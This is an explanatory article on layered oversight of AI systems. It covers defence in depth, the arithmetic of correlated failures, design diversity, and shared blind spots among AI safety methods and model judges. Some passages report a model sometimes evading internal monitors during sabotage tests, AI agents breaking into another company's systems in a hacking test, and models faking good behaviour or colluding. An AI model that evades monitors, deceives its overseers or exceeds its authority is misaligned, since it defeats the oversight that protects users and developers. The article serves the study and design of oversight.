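# Layered Oversight of AI: Protection Against Single-Point Failure and Conflict Between Overseers

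## Oversight layers and single points of failure

Layered oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having several separate checks on an AI system, so that if one misses a danger, another may catch it. Engineers first developed the idea for nuclear reactors, safety researchers brought it to medicine, and AI companies and lawmakers now apply it to systems that no single test can show to be safe.

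### One release and four overseers

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model that can write software and operate a computer on its own. An attacker could use it to break into a hospital's network. Four overseers guard against this. An AI monitor checks the model's work as it happens and stops anything that looks like an attack. An internal safety team tests the model before release and can hold it back. An outside evaluator runs its own tests and reports the results, but cannot stop anything. A public regulator can demand the evidence and delay or restrict the release.

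Real releases already look much like this. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model had to pass tests of whether it keeps to its makers' intentions before staff could use it internally. Outside testers tried to break its safeguards, and a monitor now covers all the work it does with software tools for customers. An earlier model, GPT-5.6, went first to a small group of trusted partners at the request of the US government, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

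An *overseer* is any person, institution or AI system whose job is to check another's conduct and report, block or correct it. A *layer* is one overseer, or one group acting as a unit, within a system that has several. A safety team with thirty members is one layer if it reaches one verdict. A customer who happens to notice a dangerous answer is not a layer, because checking is not the customer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats human oversight as deliberate by definition, which means an organisation has to assign the role and train the people who fill it.

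A *single-point failure* is a failure of one part that is enough to make the whole system fail. If the company had only its monitor, one overlooked attack would be enough. The usual remedy is *redundancy*, which means having more than one part that can do the same job, so that the system still works if one fails. *Defence in depth* is the broader strategy of using several barriers, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Having many barriers doesn't guarantee this, because they may all depend on the same part. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) gives the example of a building whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all run on one power supply, which is a single point of failure.

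### From trenches to reactors

In the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Defense in Depth*, the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the phrase "defense in depth" to the French and German armies of the First World War, which came to rely on a deep system of connected trenches and strong points to stop a breakthrough at the front. The people who had to keep the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, from exploding later adopted military language. Their "lines of defense" included trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. They also had a second backup shutdown system, which would have destroyed the reactor to save the operators. The phrase "defense in depth" itself seems to have appeared at Hanford in 1958. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress, and it remained in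 use.

Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, reviewed six decades of American nuclear documents and found that writers had defined "defense in depth" inconsistently, each to suit the purpose at hand. The core idea is nonetheless stable. In its glossary entry *Defense in depth*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls for independent and redundant layers, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon".

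*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by the advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), acknowledges that independent levels of defence are not feasible against some events, such as the sudden failure of the vessel that holds the reactor core. For these events, engineers rely instead on better materials, wider safety margins and regular inspection. The report also says that having several elements of defence does not justify running the plant while one of them is missing.

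### Sequence, parallel and hierarchy

Layers can stand in *sequence*, so that a danger meets them one after another. The IAEA's scheme has five levels of this kind:

1. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation.
2. Control and surveillance systems catch abnormal operation when it happens anyway.
3. Dedicated safety systems, such as emergency cooling, control the accidents that designers foresaw.
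4. Accident management limits a severe accident.
5. Emergency services outside the plant reduce the harm from radiation that has escaped.

Each level acts when the one before it fails. Later levels work in worse conditions because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left its normal state, so the IAEA's advisers put prevention first. In the AI company, the monitor's checks follow the safety team's tests, which take place before release. If the tests did not cover an attack, the monitor must deal with it when customers are already using the model.

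Layers in *parallel* do the same job at the same time, as two outside evaluators would if they tested the same model in the same week. Drouin and colleagues give the example of a ship, which is less likely to be left adrift if it has four reasonably reliable engines than if it has only one, however much effort goes into perfecting that one. Using different types of engine makes total failure even less likely.

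In an *oversight hierarchy*, some layers check the work of other layers as well as that of the AI system. Gaube and colleagues describe this arrangement in a hospital that uses AI to read scans. A radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watches for a decline in accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer can order the hospital's model to be retrained. The radiologist can also report a worrying pattern to the designer, who can deal with it.

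A layer of this sort may never examine the danger directly. If the regulator in the running example only reads the safety team's report, it can catch sloppy work but has little chance of catching an attack that the team never thought to test. If the regulator also tests the model, it acts as a second barrier as well as a check on the team's work. An organisation chart often doesn't show which of these roles the regulator has.

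### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) shows that it took shape over about ten years, with direct influence from the nuclear engineer John Wreathall. Reason presented it to doctors in *Human error* (2000). Each defensive layer, whether an alarm, a surgeon or a written procedure, is like a slice of Swiss cheese, except that its holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

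Reason gave two causes for the holes. *Active failures* are the slips, mistakes and violations of people in direct contact with the system, like the operators at Chernobyl who switched off one safety system after another. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers, managers and writers of procedures have built in, often years earlier, such as an alarm nobody trusts or an understaffed team. Reason wanted organisations to focus on latent conditions because they can be found before anything goes wrong, whereas active failures are hard to foresee in detail.

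AI companies have found latent holes in their safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs automated filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, when some 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges there. At OpenAI, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test of hacking skill. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. Because a layer protects only the paths where it is installed, both failures had more to do with where the safeguards ran than with their quality.

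The Swiss cheese model suits accidents better than attacks. Perneger (2005) points out in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that the model draws attention to randomness rather than to deliberate action. OscarD notes that an intelligent adversary can probe each layer and aim for its weakest point, and in AI oversight the adversary may be a hostile state or the AI itself.

### Misses and false blocks

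An overseer can let something dangerous pass (a *miss*) or stop something safe (a *false block*). Both errors happen because the overseer has to judge from incomplete evidence. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there seems to be enough evidence to step in. Requiring less evidence before stepping in leads to fewer misses but more false blocks, and requiring more does the opposite. Better evidence can reduce both errors.

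Both errors appear in OpenAI's account of Astra. In the company's tests with prompts designed to extract forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. That leaves about one request in twelve for other safeguards to catch. OpenAI also warns customers that the extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. False blocks can therefore reduce safety. In the running example, the monitor could stop the hospital's own technicians from finding and fixing weak spots in their network.

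Whether another overseer reduces misses or false blocks depends on how many overseers must agree to stop the model. If any one of them can stop it, a new overseer can't increase misses and may reduce them, as long as the others work as before, but it adds false blocks of its own. If all of them must agree, a new overseer makes false blocks rarer and misses more common. People who say that more layers are safer usually assume the first rule, often without stating it.

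### Layers in current practice

Defence in depth is now close to official doctrine in AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes how a developer might combine a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, states that developers already use several safeguards because each technique has limits. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind invokes it as a protection against misuse of its models.

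The companies' latest statements also describe layers of protection. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it trains Astra to stay within its authority, and that safeguards to detect and contain unauthorised actions serve "as a second layer of defense". (Training is a safeguard but not an overseer, since it does not check anyone's conduct.) Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a "multi-layered process" in which an internal forum approves each model release, and automated systems and human reviewers then watch for misuse. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) includes the outer layers in a chart that sets the company's governance bodies beside outside testers, the European Union's AI Office and the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI.

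Large companies used layered oversight long before they had AI. In the "three lines of defence" model of corporate risk control, the first line is the managers who run a business and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who set limits and watch the managers. The third is the internal auditors, who check both on behalf of the board. In the running example, the engineers who operate the monitor belong to the first line and the safety team to the second, while the evaluator and the regulator are outside the company.

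### The argument for stacking

Reduced to its steps, the case for several overseers is short.

1. Every overseer is fallible.
2. The possible harm is too great to rest on one fallible overseer.
3. Several overseers can catch what one of them misses.
4. So there should be several overseers.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Human overseers are fallible too, and Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to watching passively for long periods.

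Dung and Mai defend the second premise only for AI systems that could do catastrophic harm. They contrast defence in depth with an older hope in AI research of finding one extremely dependable safety technique, and they doubt that any single technique can be reliable enough for such high stakes.

OscarD objects that money and staff are limited, so many layers may mean many weak ones. He argues that one very secure layer would work better against a state's hackers than any number of consumer-grade firewalls. A reader of the post, zeshen, replied that safety engineers do not see a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one, because barriers are often not fully effective and even a great one needs a second. The two positions are compatible. The argument for layers supports adding an evaluator to a good safety team, but not dismissing half the team to pay for the evaluator.

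The argument also assumes that the layers can work together. But the evaluator may declare the model unsafe after the regulator has cleared it. Each may think the other has tested for attacks on hospitals, and the law may assign the same duty to both or to neither. The four steps leave out these problems, as if overseers could be added without affecting one another.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which in turn depends on *independence*, meaning that one layer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. If the layers are independent, the chance that they all miss a problem is the product of their separate chances of missing it, which soon becomes very small as layers are added. Otherwise, extra layers may add little protection. For example, if the monitor and the safety team's testing tools run on the same underlying model, a trick that deceives one may well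 deceive the other. Dung and Mai observe that layers which always fail together give no extra protection.

Developers seldom show that their layers meet this condition. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's assurance that if one layer is compromised, "others remain effective". The reviewers found no specific reason to think the safeguards were sufficient and scored the framework 10% on that point. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same complaint about the whole field, that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

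## Independence and the arithmetic of stacked layers

Independence between layers has an exact definition. Let A be the event that the monitor misses an attack and B the event that the safety team misses it. The two layers are independent if the probability of A, given that B has happened, is just the ordinary probability of A. It follows that their chances of failure multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

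With more than two layers, the rule has to hold for every group of them, so it isn't enough to check them in pairs.

If the monitor and the safety team each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. Without independence, the share that gets past both can be anywhere from 0% to 10%. It is 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks and 0% if each catches everything the other misses. Their separate error rates are the same in all these cases, so a company can't learn how many attacks get past both by measuring each overseer on its own.

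### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

The mathematics of redundancy grew out of a practical problem, which was how to build a working computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956, proposed feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them give. Suppose there are three machines, each wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if at least two machines are, which happens with probability

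3η² − 2η³

If three machines each err independently 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each errs 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Voting reduces error only when each machine is wrong less than half the time, and above 50% the majority is wrong more often than a single machine.

The device that counts the votes can also fail. If it fails 1% of the time, the error rate of the whole arrangement rises from 2.8% to about 3.7%. If it fails 10% of the time, the result is wrong about 12% of the time, and a single machine would have been better. In a long calculation one vote feeds into the next, and von Neumann showed that the error rate can stay low only if each voting device fails less than one time in six. Even then, the output can't be more reliable than the last part that handles it, a limit that also applies to anyone who settles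 disputes between overseers. He got around this limit by sending each signal along a large bundle of wires and reading the answer from the great majority of them. With enough wires, the chance of a wrong answer becomes as small as the designer likes.

Von Neumann assumed independence to keep the mathematics manageable. He remarked that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let failures depend on one another.

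Engineers nonetheless came to rely on multiplication in design. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of aviation regulation, points out that multiplication also lets them claim levels of reliability that no test could show. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, or about 114,000 years. But if a part fails with probability 1 in 10,000 over some period, and an independent backup does the same, multiplication gives a 1 in 100 million chance that both fail, without further testing. That figure depends on the assumption that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify this assumption for separately written programs at such extreme levels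 of reliability.

AI overseers work at less extreme failure rates, where testing is difficult but possible. To show with 95% confidence that three layers together miss fewer than 0.1% of attacks, a company would need to run about 3,000 realistic test attacks and have at least one layer catch each of them. To show a rate below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000.

### Common causes

On 24 June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 was flying at 37,000 feet above the Indian Ocean when all four of its engines stopped, one after another. A 747 can fly on one engine, and the industry thought losing all four was so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The plane had flown into volcanic ash, which clogged every engine. The engines restarted after the plane descended out of the cloud, and the crew landed in Jakarta.

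A simple model shows what such an event does to the arithmetic. With probability c, a shared cause disables every layer at once. Otherwise each layer fails separately, with probability q. The chance that all n layers fail is

c + (1 − c)qⁿ

Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks in total and c is 1%, which makes q about 9.1%.

| Number of layers | All miss, if independent | All miss, with the shared cause | Chance that the last layer misses what all the others missed, with the shared cause |
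|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | – |
| 2 | 1% | 1.82% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 59% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 94% |

The joint failure rate can never fall below c, however many layers are added. With four layers, a company that multiplies the separate rates will underestimate its risk about a hundredfold. As the last column shows, the fourth overseer catches 90% of attacks in general but only 6% of those that got past the other three, because most of those got through for a reason that also defeats the fourth.

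The model also suggests that, once three layers are in place, money is best spent on reducing the shared cause of failure. Adding a fourth layer lowers the joint probability of failure from 1.07% to 1.01%, and halving every layer's separate failures has about the same effect. Halving the probability of the shared cause lowers the joint probability to 0.57%.

Shared failures can have a common external cause, such as the ash, or they can be cascades, in which one failure causes another (Yellman 2006, *Redundancy in Designs*). In a cascade in July 1989, the tail engine of an American DC-10 exploded and the fragments cut all three of the plane's hydraulic systems. Each system had its own pumps and fluid, and the industry had considered a triple failure impossible. In the running example, a stolen password that opened both the monitor's settings and the safety team's tools would be an external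 cause. If the safety team wrongly listed a technique as harmless and the engineers copied the list into the monitor, that would be a cascade. The two need different remedies, since separate passwords would not stop an error from being copied.

A layer can also be broken for months without anyone noticing, because the other layers keep the system working. Downer describes a backup part in the rudder control of the Boeing 737 that the aircraft hardly ever used. The FAA warned in 1995 that the part could fail silently and leave the aircraft "a single failure away from disaster". The calculation should therefore include the time between checks. If a monitor has a 1% chance of silently breaking each month and staff check it once a year, it will be broken about 6% of the time. Monthly checks would cut that to about 0.5%.

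### Voting rules and the two errors

So far the arithmetic has covered only misses. Suppose three independent reviewers check requests to the company's model, and each passes 10% of the dangerous requests and stops 10% of the safe ones. Their combined error rates depend on how many reviewers must object to stop a request.

| Rule for stopping a request | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can stop it | 0.1% | 27.1% |
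| A majority can stop it | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree to stop it | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Under the first rule, a dangerous request gets through only if all three reviewers miss it, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. A safe request also needs all three to pass it, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the rule blocks 27.1% of safe requests. The third rule swaps these two error rates. Majority voting, which again follows von Neumann's formula, is the only one of the three rules that makes both errors less likely than they are with a single reviewer.

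That doesn't make it the best rule. Suppose that 100 requests in every 100,000 are dangerous. A majority would miss about 3 of them and stop about 2,800 safe requests. If any one reviewer could stop a request, the reviewers would miss almost no dangerous requests but stop about 27,000 safe ones. The stricter rule therefore adds roughly 9,000 false blocks for every miss it prevents. A company might accept that many false blocks for requests that could help someone build a biological weapon, but would be unlikely to for requests that could produce an insult.

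Economists have studied the same choice in firms. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz compared organisations whose members sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, so every reviewer has a veto, though none need check another's work. In a *polyarchy*, any one reviewer can approve a project, so it fails only if all of them reject it. When reviewers are equally able, a hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects and a polyarchy rejects fewer good ones. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees and the cost of each evaluation. The best committee size and the best number of votes to require then depend on the circumstances as well as on the members' skill.

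Martin Landau had argued since the 1960s that duplication in government makes it more reliable. Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both kinds of error and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. For a launch, a miss means sending up an unsafe shuttle, and a false block means keeping a safe one on the ground. Adding officials who can each stop a launch makes misses less likely and false blocks more likely. Adding officials who can each approve a launch on their own has the opposite effect, so more redundancy at NASA could have made another disaster either less or more likely, depending on which kind was added.

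Adding reviewers can increase false blocks without reducing misses. Suppose any one of three reviewers can stop a request, and they all overlook the same dangerous requests but make their false blocks independently. They still miss 10% of dangerous requests, as a single reviewer would, but the share of safe requests blocked rises from 10% to 27.1%.

### Design diversity

Ariane 5, a European rocket, first flew on 4 June 1996 with two guidance units that had identical hardware and software, one active and the other ready to take over. Less than 40 seconds into the flight, the software produced a number too large for it to handle, and both units shut down, the backup a fraction of a second before the active one. The rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded at about 3,700 metres, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The backup would have helped if a component in the first unit had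 broken, but it couldn't protect against a fault in the software that both were running.

Engineers respond with *design diversity*, which means building redundant parts differently so that they have different weaknesses. Downer describes several ways to do this. A manufacturer can give the parts to separate teams and hope their designs differ. It can also require differences, for instance by making the teams write in different programming languages. A more thorough method is *functional diversity*, in which the parts work from different inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite.

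The best-known test of separate teams is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. It studied *N-version programming*, in which several people write the same program separately and a vote decides the output. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same errors from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

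Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were each right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The gap is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance.

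The students had made the same mistakes without talking to one another. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification, so they blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several faults in common with others. Advocates of N-version programming disputed the findings. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. They had originally claimed only that voting may be less effective than the theory predicts, not that it is useless, and they had limited that claim to one small program.

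Reviewers who never communicate can still fail together because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of missing an ordinary attack and a 55% chance of missing an unusual one, and that one attack in ten is unusual. The reviewer then misses 10% overall. Now take three such reviewers whose errors on any particular attack are independent. All three will miss the same attack about 1.7% of the time, roughly seventeen times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their overall rates, because nearly all their joint failures are on unusual attacks. If a second reviewer sees only the attacks that the first missed, the second will miss about a third of them. For layers in sequence, the useful figure is therefore how well a layer does on the cases that earlier layers missed, which a company can measure by testing the layer on those cases.

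*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would have been expected in a million cases, but there were 429. Many programs contained the same geometrical error. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points and instead found the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The paper traces the theory of such shared difficulty to Eckhardt and Lee.

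Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible set of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set, and 68% of the sets never failed. But the sets that did fail averaged about 416 failures, with a maximum of 419. Voting removed nearly all of the individual mistakes, including those of one very poor program that accounted for over half of all single failures, but it had almost no effect on the shared mistake. Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is worth using, which is compatible with what Knight and Leveson found.

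*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test that gives some idea of how much each sort of diversity helps. Twelve AI models, none of them among today's strongest, wrote programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was about 25%. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions hardly helped at all. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a program had to accept, than on ordinary ones, which is a bad sign for safety because extreme cases tend to matter most there.

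Nogueira and colleagues also found that no combination of models beat the best single model. The most reliable pair produced correct results 97% of the time, while the stronger model in that pair was correct 98% of the time alone. Adding a different but weaker overseer can therefore make a vote worse. It does less damage if any one overseer can stop the model, because the weaker overseer can then add only false blocks. Overseers need to be tested directly to find out how far they share blind spots, as AI programmers do.

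Functional diversity goes further than separate teams, but it also has limits. Someone has to decide which differences count, and Downer notes that no list of them can be complete. Parts that differ in every listed respect may still face the same conditions. In 1982, engines from four different makers would all have taken in the same ash. If every maker designs for birds of up to four pounds, a twenty-pound swan could damage any of their engines. In the running example, the monitor, the safety team and the evaluator might all use different tools and still rely on the assumption that an attack on a hospital begins with a suspicious command. A regulator that also collects reports of break-ins from hospitals would have evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption, but only after the harm had begun.

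### Failures that do damage

Multiplying failure rates makes sense only if a part that fails simply stops working. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Each engine therefore explodes with probability 1% and stops quietly with probability 9%. With n engines, the aircraft is lost if any of them explodes or if all of them stop, and the chance of that is

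1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

This comes to 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two, 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four. The second engine greatly reduces the risk, but each engine after that increases the risk of an explosion by more than it reduces the risk of losing all power. According to Downer, Boeing reached the same conclusion, with very different probabilities, when it argued that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more.

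The result depends heavily on the numbers. If only one failure in a thousand were an explosion, the imaginary aircraft would be lost about 1% of the time with two engines and 0.05% of the time with four. Yellman, drawing on the service record of large jet engines, thought that an earlier article had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. Whether another part is worth adding depends on how often it fails and how much damage each failure does.

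An overseer could itself cause harm through a leak. An outside evaluator needs access to things an attacker would want, such as a version of the model without its safeguards or a list of prompts that get past the monitor. If someone steals the model from the evaluator and runs it elsewhere, none of the company's other layers can stop them. Testing can also cause harm directly, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test of hacking skill. False alarms are dangerous if people act on them quickly. Downer cites Scott Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices in the American missile-warning system had nearly triggered nuclear wars.

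Even a small risk of this kind can cancel the benefit of a new layer, as the earlier common-cause figures show. With a 1% shared cause, a fourth overseer lowers the chance that an attack gets past everyone from 1.074% to 1.007%, or by about 7 in 10,000. If the company faces one serious attack a year, adding the fourth overseer makes it safer only when that overseer's chance of causing an equally serious leak is below about 7 in 10,000 a year. This assumes that the other three keep working as hard as before.

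Engineers limit such damage by isolating parts. Jet engines sit apart on the wing, in casings that must contain the fragments of a broken fan blade. How much isolation is enough is a matter of judgement. When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules on separating backup wiring but interpreted them differently, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process.

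If an AI company has its evaluator test the model on the company's own servers, without taking a copy, the evaluator has much less to leak. But the evaluator then sees only what the company's systems provide, so a fault in those systems could mislead the evaluator and the safety team at the same time.

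## Shared failure among AI safety methods and AI overseers

AI developers train most of their models in similar ways and often use one model to check another. Oversight layers built this way may share weaknesses, as separately written programs did in the experiments with students and AI agents. Some researchers have looked for shared weaknesses in AI safety methods, and others have measured how often models make the same mistakes.

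### Seven methods and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai asked which safety methods would fail under the same conditions. They chose seven methods of *alignment*, which means making an AI system behave as people intend:

- *Human feedback:* people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- *AI feedback:* another model does the rating, following written principles.
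- *Weak-to-strong generalisation:* a strong model trains on a weaker supervisor's answers, in the hope that it will end up better than the supervisor.
- *Debate:* two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- *Representation engineering:* researchers find the activity inside a model that goes with a trait such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken it.
- *Scientist AI:* a proposed kind of system would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own.
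- *Iterated amplification:* a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats the process.

They then listed seven *failure modes*, or conditions in which a method has a real chance of failing. A method may cost so much that developers won't use it. AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. A model may learn early in training to fake good behaviour. Several AIs may collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model behave badly in general, which is known as *emergent misalignment*. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. Finally, a model that behaves well in training may behave dangerously in new situations.

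In this version of their table, "yes" means that the method is vulnerable.

| Method | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Difficult judging | Unsafe generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
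| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fit most easily into current training, but they share five failure modes. A developer that combines all three gains little protection against a model that has learnt to fake good behaviour, because the model could do so under each method.

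Debate and representation engineering make a better pair. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering would miss, while representation engineering does not depend on judges or on AIs refusing to collude. Both still fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations, and it is still unclear whether debate works in practice. On paper, Scientist AI and representation engineering do better still, with no failure mode marked "yes" for both. But Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong incentive not to build one. Adding a second method that is easier to adopt doesn't solve that problem, because the Scientist AI layer would still be missing.

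In their table, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but in their text they say it may be prone to both. Their closing discussion matches the text on deception, since they name only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions. If the text is correct, iterated amplification has three or four failure modes rather than two, which weakens their claim that it is among the methods with the fewest. The table and text also differ on Scientist AI, which has a question mark under capability jumps in the table but a definite failure mode in the text.

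All these ratings are judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A "yes" has no probability attached, and two methods that are both vulnerable to deception might still fail against different deceptive models. Readers can use the table to look for possible shared failures, but not to calculate how often they happen. The table also leaves out monitoring, testing and regulation, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently from training.

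### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models tested on about 14,000 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models tested on about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

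Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and design. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. A company that used one for its monitor and the other for its safety tests would have had little more than one layer of protection.

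Models can wrongly block the same cases, as well as miss the same ones. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the roughly 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but the result suggests that a customer whom one AI overseer wrongly turns away can't count on a fairer answer from the next.

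When one model marks another's work, shared errors make the marks too generous. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a new measure of similarity. Simple agreement would be misleading, because accurate models agree mainly by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The new measure therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

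similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree only as much as expected, and a score of 1 means they agree completely.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to some 8,700 questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a judge from Alibaba's Qwen family accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% right against 41%. Choosing a judge from another developer doesn't fully solve the problem, because models from different developers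 can also be similar.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. People are likely to rely more on AI overseers as models' mistakes become harder for humans to spot, so shared errors may become more common as they matter more.

However, differences between models can be useful. In the weak-to-strong experiments, the average accuracy of strong models rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after they were trained on the answers of supervisors that were right 79.2% of the time. They gained most where the two models had made different mistakes. This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues note that proving a cause would require making models less similar without making them less capable.

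### From two overseers to sixty-seven

With two overseers, the chance that both miss a problem depends on how often each misses and on how far their errors go together:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. Suppose each overseer misses 20% of problems and r is 0.36. Both will miss the same 9.8% of problems, compared with 4% if their errors were independent. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces the share both miss to 8.2%. Keeping r at 0.36 but cutting each overseer's miss rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

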